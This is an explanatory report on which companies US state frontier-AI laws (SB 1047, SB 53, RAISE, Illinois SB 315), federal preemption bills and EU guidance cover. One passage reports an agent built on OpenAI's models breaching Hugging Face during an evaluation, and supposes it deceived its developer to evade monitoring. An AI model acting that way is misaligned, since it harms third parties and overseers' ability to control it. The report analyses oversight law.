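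In the same essay, Amodei proposed wider legal duties. Companies would have to assess risks each time they began training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and the government could block training, internal deployment or commercial release. Naming internal deployment separately avoids the ambiguity of a promise that refers only to "deployment".

### Investors, cloud hosts and buyers

All these promises concern a company's own models, so in the running case only the lab would make them. The lab promises to hire an auditor, but the tester makes no promises even if it does the auditing. Once the lab no longer needed the cloud firm's chips, the firm could rent them to a competitor that had made no promises.

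Some companies that supply computing power have signed joint commitments. Amazon and Microsoft signed in both 2023 and 2024, but as developers of their own models. Nvidia, which sells the chips that much of the industry uses, signed the 2026 accord, whose controls also apply only to a company's own models, not to those its customers train. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times.

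Nothing in Anthropic's pause terms obliges its investors, which Time reported include Amazon and Google, to accept slower growth or to withhold money from a less careful lab. A buyer such as the bank can likewise keep using its current model during a release pause or switch to another supplier.

There are practical reasons to leave investors and cloud firms out of these commitments. The lab decides when training starts and knows most about the model, while an investor with a small stake may know only what the lab publishes. A cloud firm could still make a promise suited to its role, such as renting chips for very large training runs only to labs with a published safety policy. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for binding federal rules would not require that. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal placed its duties on developers that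 train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

A voluntary promise can become legally binding when a statute requires the company to keep it, as SB 53 does for the frameworks that large frontier developers publish. But a company may have more than one safety document. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and interprets this as having one document for the law and another "for real".

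Anthropic could face a civil penalty for using a new model before the 14-day wait ended if it wrote the wait into its compliance framework. The state would have a much weaker case if the wait appeared only in Amodei's essay. The Attorney General might still argue that a company's other policies count as a framework, because the statute defines one as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whatever they are called. An essay announcing an experiment would fit that definition less easily than the Responsible Scaling Policy would.

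Promises can also acquire legal force in other ways:

- **Contract.** If the lab promised the bank in a signed agreement to test each new version before supplying it, the bank could sue over a breach. The loan applicants usually could not, because they are not parties to the agreement.
- **Statements to investors and consumers.** A company that falsely describes its safety practices may face claims from investors under securities law or action by a consumer protection agency. These rules punish deception, so a company that honestly announces a change of policy has much less to fear.
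- **Codes recognised by law.** Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. A signatory that ignores the code loses that way of proving compliance, and the duties remain.

The signatories of the White House accord acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Anthropic went further in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, arguing that state laws requiring companies to publish their safety practices were no longer sufficient. However, a company that can be fined for breaking its published framework has a reason to promise less in it.

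### The case for flexible wording

Another reason to tolerate loose wording is that nobody yet knows which safety measures work best. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared early safety policies to the first version of a software product, which a company releases quickly and then improves. He argued that research thorough enough to support polished standards could take decades, and that companies would learn faster by trying imperfect commitments. He wanted critics to focus less on missing rigour and more on how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions they list. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, which showed the weakness of this approach in February 2026 when it revised its commitments by removing the most demanding part.

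Critics of loose wording mostly worry about enforcement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a proposed framework for frontier AI, argued that defining its terms "is what determines whether anything is enforceable". The framework required a government evaluation before release, but the evaluators could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluators missed a deadline. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a related objection to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and banking regulators, arguing that banks take their regulators seriously because the government can impose serious penalties. By that reasoning, a precise definition of the 14-day wait would help an evaluator spot a breach but would not give anyone the power to punish it.

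Karnofsky's argument is strongest for a company's testing methods. The company may need to replace a test for dangerous biological knowledge every few months as models improve, so a promise to use one particular test would soon be obsolete. It has much less reason to be vague about when testing must happen. It could promise to test every new model before more than 20 employees use it, and still change the tests as often as it liked. Outsiders could then see if the company later raised the number to 2,000, just as they could see Anthropic remove its pause commitment.

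## Frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois, 2024–2026

American states that regulate the most powerful AI models have placed duties on whoever carries out a very large training run, and have made little use of the EU's product-law roles. California's legislature passed the first such bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. SB 1047 had separate rules for firms that fine-tune someone else's model and for firms that rent out chips. The three later laws, in California, New York and Illinois, cover fewer kinds of participant and have no separate rules for either type of firm.

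### What SB 1047 would have covered

The version that both houses sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), placed most duties on the developer of a "covered model". Until 2027, a model could qualify in two ways:

- Its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.
- Someone made it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

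The developer would have estimated the cost at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. From 2027, a state agency would have set the numbers of operations by regulation, while the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation.

When a law sets both a minimum training cost and a minimum amount of computing, falling prices can take models out of its scope. If 10^24 operations cost $1 million, a model trained with 1.5×10^26 operations costs $150 million and qualifies. If the price of computing halved, the same training run would cost $75 million and the model would no longer qualify. The later laws define a frontier model by computing alone, so they cover more models as computing gets cheaper.

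At $1 million per 10^24 operations, the lab in the running case would have spent about $300 million on its run and been a developer. The software firm used 6×10^24 operations, a fifth of the amount in the fine-tuning test, and would have spent about $6 million, so it would not have become a developer.

Models that did not meet the fine-tuning test could still be "covered model derivatives", for which the original developer would have kept some duties. These derivatives included exact copies, copies combined with other software, copies altered by means other than fine-tuning, and some fine-tuned copies. The developer would have had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent it. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Other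 duties, such as keeping the ability to shut a model down, applied only to derivatives that the developer controlled.

The clause on fine-tuned copies appears to contain a drafting error. It covers copies fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. As worded, it excludes all cheaper fine-tuning, including the software firm's and even a few thousand dollars' worth of training that removes a model's safeguards. The lab might have argued that it owed nothing for such versions. The state could have replied that the software firm had arguably made a derivative anyway by combining the model with other software. It could also have pointed out that the lab's tests of the original model had to address later modifications, a term that included fine-tuning at any price. The second reply is stronger because it holds however the fine-tuned copy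 is classified.

Operators of computing clusters had duties of their own. A cluster qualified if its machines shared a data-centre network faster than 100 gigabits per second, were suitable for AI training and had a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, the smallest such cluster would need about 12 days for 10^26 operations and 35 days for the lab's run. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator needed written procedures to:

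- establish who the customer was, how it paid and what business purpose it had
- assess whether the customer meant to train a covered model, and check again before each later use on that scale
- record the network addresses and times of the customer's administrative access
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request
- shut down promptly any resources that the customer was using to train or operate models

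These duties depended on the amount of computing, whatever its purpose, so the cloud firm would have had to ask a large weather-forecasting service the same questions. The text also set no period over which to count, so a customer that rented a modest number of chips for several years might eventually have used enough computing to trigger the duties. A shutdown could also have affected more than training. If the lab served its model to customers from the same cluster, shutting it down would have cut off every business relying on the model.

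The fines were much heavier for developers than for cluster operators. An operator faced up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations. A developer whose violation caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, faced up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for any later violation. For the lab, that would be about $30 million and $90 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages. The lab could not have made the software firm accept this liability in return for access to the model, because the bill voided such contract terms.

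### Objections, replies and the veto

Much of the opposition concerned liability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that the bill would have created new statutory liability for developers whose models caused or materially enabled critical harms, and required them to build in "full shutdown" capabilities. In a later article, Carnegie (2025) adds a third complaint, about the "know-your-customer" checks for cloud firms, which resemble banks' identity checks.

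Supporters of SB 1047 warned that AI could help people obtain weapons of mass destruction or mount dangerous cyberattacks, and said that California should act if Congress would not. On liability, they pointed out that California law already makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care, a rule the California Senate Judiciary Committee set out in its analysis of the bill. SB 1047's standard of reasonable care was similar, but the bill was new in starting the duty before training and in letting the state enforce it without waiting for an injured person to sue.

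The shutdown objection was weaker than it sounded, because the requirement in the enrolled text covered only models the developer controlled. A lab that published its model's weights had no duty to switch off copies on other people's computers. Developers of open models had more reason to worry about the duty of reasonable care, which also covered derivatives outside their control, because a developer can do very little about an open model after release.

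Legislators had already made coverage easier to predict. The version before the Senate committee also covered some models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The final text dropped that provision and added the cost test.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, citing concerns about which models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024). He was worried about small, specialised models, and also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade association, describes his reason rather differently in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), saying he thought the bill was too broadly written and not appropriately based on risk.

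Newsom's complaint was roughly that SB 1047 was both too broad and too narrow because it regulated models by size rather than use. The bill would have applied every duty to the lab's model even if customers used it only to edit emails, but none to a small model that decided thousands of loan applications.

### SB 53 keeps the size test and lightens the duties

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group, whose final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would describe their own safety practices and the government would gain ways to check them. SB 53 put this into law in September 2025. A California State Assembly committee analysis notes that the law sets no particular standards for the companies' safety plans. The law mainly requires developers to explain what they do.

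Judged by the veto message alone, SB 53 was a surprising bill to sign, because it keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and still leaves out small, specialised models. In the act's findings, according to the text in AGORA, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". But SB 53's duties are far lighter than those in the vetoed bill. It has no ban on risky releases and no shutdown requirement, and it doesn't cover cluster operators.

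Its main terms are the ones already applied to the running case. A frontier developer is "large" if its revenue exceeds $500 million, and it deploys a model when it gives a third party access. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run in which it intends to pass the threshold, so the lab's duties start well before it has a finished model.

The revenue does not have to come from AI, so a supermarket chain with more than $500 million in revenue would become a large frontier developer as soon as it trained a frontier model. Outsiders can easily check whether a company exceeds the threshold if it publishes accounts. However, revenue measures whether a developer can afford to comply and is a poor measure of how dangerous its model is.

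Legislators narrowed the bill further before it passed. In September 2025 a California State Assembly committee listed the changes, which included a less stringent transparency report for developers below $500 million and exemptions for information already publicly available in much the same form. Certain kinds of "critical safety incident" would also now require actual harm, a change that mattered in the law's first year.

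### Whether a fine-tuner becomes a frontier developer

SB 53 has no fine-tuning test like SB 1047's, so whether it covers the software firm depends on how two of its definitions interact. The wording probably excludes the firm, but the argument for including it is stronger than it first appears.

The counting rule adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. The software firm's version therefore totals 3.06×10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier model.

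The definition of a frontier developer then requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the "technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model. Someone arguing that the act covers the software firm would say that the counting rule is one of those specifications, so the original run counts toward the firm's total. The act also requires courts to interpret it liberally.

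But the software firm never used the lab's computing in any ordinary sense. If inherited computing counted, a student who spent $50 fine-tuning an open frontier model and put the result online would have to publish a transparency report and notify the state of critical safety incidents. One aim in the findings is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The clause on the yearly review of definitions is more direct, because its aim is for "frontier developer" to mean developers "who are themselves at the frontier".

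New York offers some further evidence because its final law closely follows California's. Under the memorandum that accompanied Governor Kathy Hochul's signing of the state's first text, if an unaffiliated third party has modified a model, the original developer may state in its incident report that its knowledge is limited. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces the passage. This allowance makes most sense if the lab still has to report an accident involving the software firm's version.

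So the counting rule mostly prevents a single lab from staying under the threshold by dividing its training into stages. A lab that trained a base model with 9×10^25 operations and then applied 4×10^25 of reinforcement learning would have to count the total, 1.3×10^26, which is over the threshold.

The rule works less well when different companies carry out the stages of training. Suppose one firm trains a base model with 8×10^25 operations and an unconnected firm trains it further with another 3×10^25. The result, at 1.1×10^26, is a frontier model. But neither firm has used 10^26 operations, so on the more natural reading the model has no frontier developer and nobody has to publish anything about it. SB 1047 would probably have missed this case too, because its fine-tuning test applied only to models built from one that was already covered. This gap could matter more if companies buy or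 download base models and use more of their computing for later stages of training.

### New York's two texts

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with definitions closer to SB 1047's. The act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The New York State Senate text also covered models made from a frontier model by "knowledge distillation", which means training one model, usually smaller, to imitate another. The version that passed covered a distilled model only if its computing cost more than $5 million.

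Distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability to another model with a small fraction of the computing, so a threshold based only on operations will miss the distilled model. If the lab had spent $6 million distilling its big model into a cheaper one, both would have been frontier models under the 2025 text. A small rival doing the same would have had a frontier model but few duties, because the act's obligations fell on large developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train such models.

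The 2025 text also defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, that a large developer's model caused or materially enabled in certain ways. Harm inflicted by another person counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in it, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm by reasonable means.

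This test was hard to meet for rare disasters. If a terrorist used the lab's model to help build a weapon, the lab could reply that terrorism was a possible but hardly probable consequence of releasing it. Almost any particular catastrophe is improbable beforehand, so the test might have excused developers in exactly the cases the act was meant to cover.

Hochul signed this text on 19 December 2025, only after legislative leaders had agreed to replace it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". For three months the law contained definitions that nobody expected to enforce. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) said in early January that it would analyse the agreed changes rather than the law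 as enacted.

The New York State Senate text shows that the amendment replaced the whole article. The new article uses California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). This change removed the $100 million cost test and, with it, the distillation clause. A distilled model is now covered only if it meets the operations threshold, like any other model.

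New York also dropped the phrases "substantial factor" and "probable consequence", so a terrorist's plan no longer has to be a probable consequence of the developer's activities. The state now uses California's concept of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage.

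The looser test now has milder consequences, so it is less of a victory for the act's supporters than it looks. In 2025, whether a developer could deploy its model depended partly on the concept of critical harm. Under the final law, a large developer must assess catastrophic risk, plan for it and write about it.

### The three laws compared

Illinois followed in early July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Latham & Watkins (2026) describe it as based largely on the California and New York laws. The definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's wording on affiliates and catastrophic risk.

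| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Frontier developer; most duties fall on large frontier developers | Same | Same |
| Act that requires a transparency report | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Same | Same |
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations; "large" means revenue above $500 million, with affiliates | Same | Same |
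| Registration | None | Disclosure statement every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs | Disclosure statement every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for disclosure statements; 1 January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |

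The figure of 10^26 operations is older than any of these laws. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used it to decide which developers had to report to the federal government, as McDermott Will & Schulte's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out. States have kept it partly because a shared number lets a lab work out its position once. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers operate across the country.

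The three laws differ most clearly on registration. California has no official list of frontier developers and relies on companies to recognise that they meet the definition. New York requires large frontier developers to file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois's annual statement covers corporate identity, ownership and points of contact, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). Where filing is required, the regulator could at least ask a company that seems to qualify why it has not filed.

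New York's regulator can also write rules, which may allow it to settle disputed terms without a new statute. California's process is slower because its Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the thresholds for computing operations itself. Slower revision suits companies that plan training runs a year ahead, but the law may lag behind the models.

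In the running case, all three laws cover the lab and none covers the cloud firm or the bank. The software firm is probably outside all of them too. The Illinois duties should still affect it indirectly, because National Law Review expects them to change suppliers' contracts and customers' checks on what they buy. For example, a bank might require its supplier to pass on any incident report about the underlying model.

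Colorado's AI Act of 2024 placed obligations on developers of high-risk systems and on deployers, such as banks, that used them in decisions about credit, jobs, housing and similar matters, much as the EU does. In May 2026, Colorado replaced the act with a law based on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that the change removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

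### How many companies qualify

Rough estimates suggest that these laws cover few companies. Brookings estimated that SB 53 covers five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. National Law Review says that Illinois's law probably covers "a handful" of the largest developers, and that the number may grow as computing gets cheaper.

Both figures are best read as counts of large frontier developers. A start-up with little revenue that had trained a model above the threshold would also be a frontier developer and would have to publish a transparency report, but nobody seems to have counted such companies. Outsiders cannot easily count them because they would need to know how much computing power each company had used. Filings in New York and Illinois will not help much if only large developers have to make them.

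### What the first year of SB 53 showed

Companies began complying with SB 53 in January 2026, although several of its terms had no settled meaning. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the act does not specify when discovery happens. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, advised companies to write their own definition of "discover". If an engineer at the lab notices strange activity on 1 May, and the security team confirms on 20 May that the lab lost control of a model and that someone was hurt, the deadline is 16 May if discovery means noticing the activity and 4 June if it means confirming the incident.

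Illinois avoided most of this problem. Its 72-hour deadline starts when the lab learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, a standard very close to SB 1047's. Lawyers can still argue over what is reasonable, but the lab could not wait for its final investigation before reporting.

The same guide advised lawyers to identify every use that might count as deployment. SB 53 defines "affiliate" for adding up revenue but does not define the "third party" whose access turns a release into a deployment. If the lab gave its model to a sister company to use in its products, the lab could argue that nobody outside the group had access. The state could answer that a separate company is a third party, since the act mentions affiliates where it treats them together.

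The term "substantially modified" is just as open. A developer must publish a new transparency report before deploying a substantially modified version of its model, but each large developer sets its own criteria for substantial modification in its safety framework, so two labs could release similar upgrades and only one might have to report. Smaller frontier developers do not have to write a framework, so the act gives them no criteria.

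An accident in July 2026 raised the question of how much the definition of an incident leaves out. OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where people share open models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during an internal evaluation of the agent's hacking ability and involved an unreleased model.

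SB 53 probably did not require a report, though this seems close to the kind of event that safety laws are meant to bring to light. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a cyberattack by a model acting alone counts only if the harm amounts to a catastrophe. If the agent deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring, that would be reportable in some circumstances even without an injury. SB 1047 would have given the state a stronger case, because its definition included any incident in which a model acting on its own, or a failure of important controls, demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

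California has not yet settled which companies its frontier-model rules should cover. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, still listed "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the state's early design choices. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions are due by 1 January 2027. The case for waiting is that SB 53 was meant to produce evidence for later laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point when technology changes too fast for detailed rules. But a narrow definition of an incident reduces the evidence that reaches the state.

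### Federal bills that would override state law

Congress can override state laws by statute, which is called preemption, but it has not done so for frontier AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and California's SB 53 has remained in force.

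The industry mainly argues that companies cannot follow fifty sets of rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the association's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but this figure depends on its own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. The industry's argument has some force for AI laws in general, but it is weaker for frontier models because the three states have adopted nearly the same definitions.

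In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI while letting states regulate its use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft's safety duties applied to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

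Their narrower FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. As introduced, it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable law and state rules for deployers and users.

Under that bill, the definition of "developer" would decide both who had federal duties and which state rules survived. Illinois could impose a new audit on the software firm if a court treated it as a deployer, but not if the court treated it as a developer because it fine-tunes models. The meaning of "new" is also uncertain. California's duties have applied since January 2026, but Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028, and a company might argue that the audits were still new when the federal law passed.

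Trahan proposed a different approach on 19 November, in a summary of a revised bill. Federal law would set a minimum standard and override only state laws that were less protective. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not released the full text.

A federal floor is simple to apply to deadlines. If federal law required incident reports within 72 hours, that deadline would presumably replace California's 15 days. Definitions of who is covered are harder to rank because neither the federal nor the state test is more protective in every case. The FRONTIER Act's mix of revenue and spending would cover some labs that the states' revenue test misses, but the states' test would cover a high-revenue company that had spent less than $1 billion on AI.

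Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Representative Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill might not have covered that breach, because it applies only to systems offered to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing.

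Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, while Trump remains president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in frontier-model rules but describes their scope and timing as uncertain because government is divided. Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends. If Congress passes nothing in December, New York's law and the first Illinois duties will take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new members take their seats.

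## The Commission's guidelines on modified and jointly built models, 2025

The EU has official guidance, which the American frontier-model laws lack, on who is responsible for a general-purpose AI model that several parties have built or changed. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025, about two weeks before the duties they interpret began to apply. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Most must also write technical documentation and give information to firms that build on the model. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

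The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They matter because the Commission alone enforces these duties and has said it will act on its own interpretation. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, have a model recalled and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues".

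As far as the public record shows, the Commission had not revised the guidelines by early December 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates them to 18 July 2026, but this looks like a mistake for 2025. The guidelines cover only the AI Act, so they do not determine who must compensate an injured person.

### Contractors, repositories, consortia and excluded markets

If the lab in the running case had paid a contractor to do all the training and released the model under its own name, the lab would still be the provider. The contractor would have no provider duties for that model, even though it would know far more about the training. The lab would have to document the training, so its contract would need to give it the contractor's records.

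The lab is also the provider if it uploads its model to a public repository that the cloud firm runs. Uploading a model for download in the EU for the first time places it on the market, and the European Commission treats the developer, not the host, as the provider. If hosts had provider duties for every model they stored, they would have to document thousands of training runs they had never seen.

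When different organisations develop a model for a consortium that then places it on the market, the provider is "usually the coordinator", though it may be the consortium itself. Suppose five universities each contribute 4×10^24 FLOP to training one model. The total is 2×10^25, so the model is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the coordinating university would probably have a provider's duties for the whole model, despite contributing a fifth of the compute. The guidelines give such a model a provider, whereas under the more natural reading of California's definition, a jointly trained model can end up without a developer.

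The Commission does not explain what makes a member the coordinator. The coordinator could be the university that signed the grant agreement, the one that managed the training or the one that holds the weights. The Act's definition of a provider includes any "other body", which may cover a consortium that is not a company, but one with no assets would be hard to fine. Members would be wise to agree in advance who will be the coordinator.

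Suppose the lab supplies its model to the software firm in Canada, and the firm builds it into a credit system for a bank in France. By default, the model reaches the EU market when the system does, and the lab is the model's provider. But if the lab has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other firms' systems, the software firm becomes the model's provider.

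The firm would become the provider of a 3×10^26 FLOP model whether or not it had fine-tuned the model. It would have to describe a training process it did not run and assess the model's systemic risks, which it probably could not do without the lab's help. So in practice, the exclusion would work mostly as a warning not to sell in the EU.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

Article 25 of the AI Act covers altered high-risk systems, but no article has an equivalent rule for altered general-purpose models. The preamble says only that fine-tuning may produce new models and that a provider's duties should then be limited to the modification. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* discusses two readings of this, one in which only the original provider ever has duties and another in which a downstream modifier can become a provider too.

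They prefer the second reading, partly because the original provider often does not know that anyone has fine-tuned its model. They also imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If modifiers could not be providers, nobody would have to assess the resulting, much riskier chatbot.

The Commission also accepts that someone who modifies a model can become a provider, but only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

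The lab trained its model with 3×10^26 FLOP, so the one-third threshold is 10^26 FLOP. The software firm used 6×10^24 FLOP, or 2% of the original amount, which is far below the threshold. The firm provides a credit system but not a new general-purpose model.

The result changes if the software firm does not know how much computing the lab used. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. The software firm used nearly twice that amount.

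| Version of the test | Line for the lab's model | The firm's 6×10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation paper, April 2025 | About 3×10^24 | Above |
| Final guidelines, original compute known or estimable | 10^26 | Below |
| Final guidelines, original compute neither known nor estimable | About 3.3×10^24 | Above |

In its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), the Commission first proposed a single threshold of roughly 3×10^24 FLOP for modifying any systemic-risk model. The final guidelines replaced it with one third of the compute used to train the original model, and kept the old figure for modifiers who don't know how much compute that was. This fallback is cautious because it is the lowest threshold the one-third rule can give for a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

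Oddly, the same fine-tuning of the same model can carry different duties depending on whether the lab discloses how much compute it used to train the model. A European Commission question-and-answer page lists computing resources among the things a provider must document for the authorities, but not among the things it must tell its customers. A lab that keeps its training compute secret could therefore cause its customers to take on extra duties, without any disadvantage to itself. Customers with any bargaining power should ask for the figure in their contracts.

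The software firm may not need to know exactly how much compute the lab used. The firm would be below the threshold if the lab had used at least 1.8×10^25 FLOP, three times the firm's own amount. If the lab had published a report identifying the model as a frontier model under California's SB 53, the firm would know that the lab had used more than 10^26 FLOP and could reasonably claim to have estimated the figure well enough.

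### What a new provider owes

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and data summary have to cover only the data it added. If it is outside the EU, it must generally also appoint a representative there.

The software firm would have many more duties if the original was a systemic-risk model, because the modified version is then presumed to be one too. The firm would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, and it would also have to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and secure it. In April the Commission had said explicitly that such a modifier must assess the whole modified model anew. It did not repeat this in the final text, but it is hard to see how anyone could assess a model's systemic risk by looking only at the fine-tuning.

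The firm could argue that its version was no longer a general-purpose model because it was good only at judging loans. That argument would work for a truly narrow model, but a large language model fine-tuned on loan files can usually still write code and answer questions about chemistry.

Liability also depends on who counts as the modifier. Many labs fine-tune models on their own machines using examples that customers upload, without releasing the weights. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the customer or the original provider made the change. If the lab counts as the modifier, the customer's version is part of the lab's model. A later AI Office document also links the modifier's duties to its operational control, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models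 under AI Act*.

The Commission considers everything a provider does after the start of the main training run to be part of the same model's lifecycle, so the one-third test does not apply to the lab itself. If the lab added 2×10^26 FLOP of further training, it would still have one model and would need to keep that model's documentation and risk assessment up to date. An unrelated firm that did the same training would become the provider of a new model.

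### Two modifiers, each below the line

Suppose a search company fine-tunes the lab's model with 9×10^25 FLOP and supplies the result to a legal publisher, which trains it with another 9×10^25. Each firm has used 30% of the lab's total compute. Together they have used 60%, which would put a single firm well over the threshold.

The guidelines have no rule for adding up the work of unconnected modifiers. The publisher could treat either the lab's model or the search company's version as its "original", and it would be below the line in both cases:

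- measured against the lab's model, the line is 10^26 FLOP
- measured against the search company's version, which embodies 3.9×10^26 FLOP, the line is 1.3×10^26

If compute is the only test, neither company becomes a provider, and the lab remains the only one. But the Commission justifies the threshold partly on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change systemic risk. That reasoning applies equally to a 60% modification made in two steps.

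Because the one-third figure is only an indicator, the Commission could still compare the publisher's model with the lab's and find a significant change. But the publisher would object, with some justification, that it was being held responsible for the search company's half of the work. The gap is smaller if one company acted for the other. If the publisher had paid the search company to do its half, the contractor example suggests that all the work would count as the publisher's.

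A related gap affects models just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and another firm modifies it using 2×10^24 more, for a total of 1.1×10^25. Because the total exceeds the threshold, the European Commission's April paper would have made the modifier a provider with systemic-risk duties, provided it could be expected to know the original figure. The paper's reason was that otherwise nobody would have assessed the systemic risks of either version.

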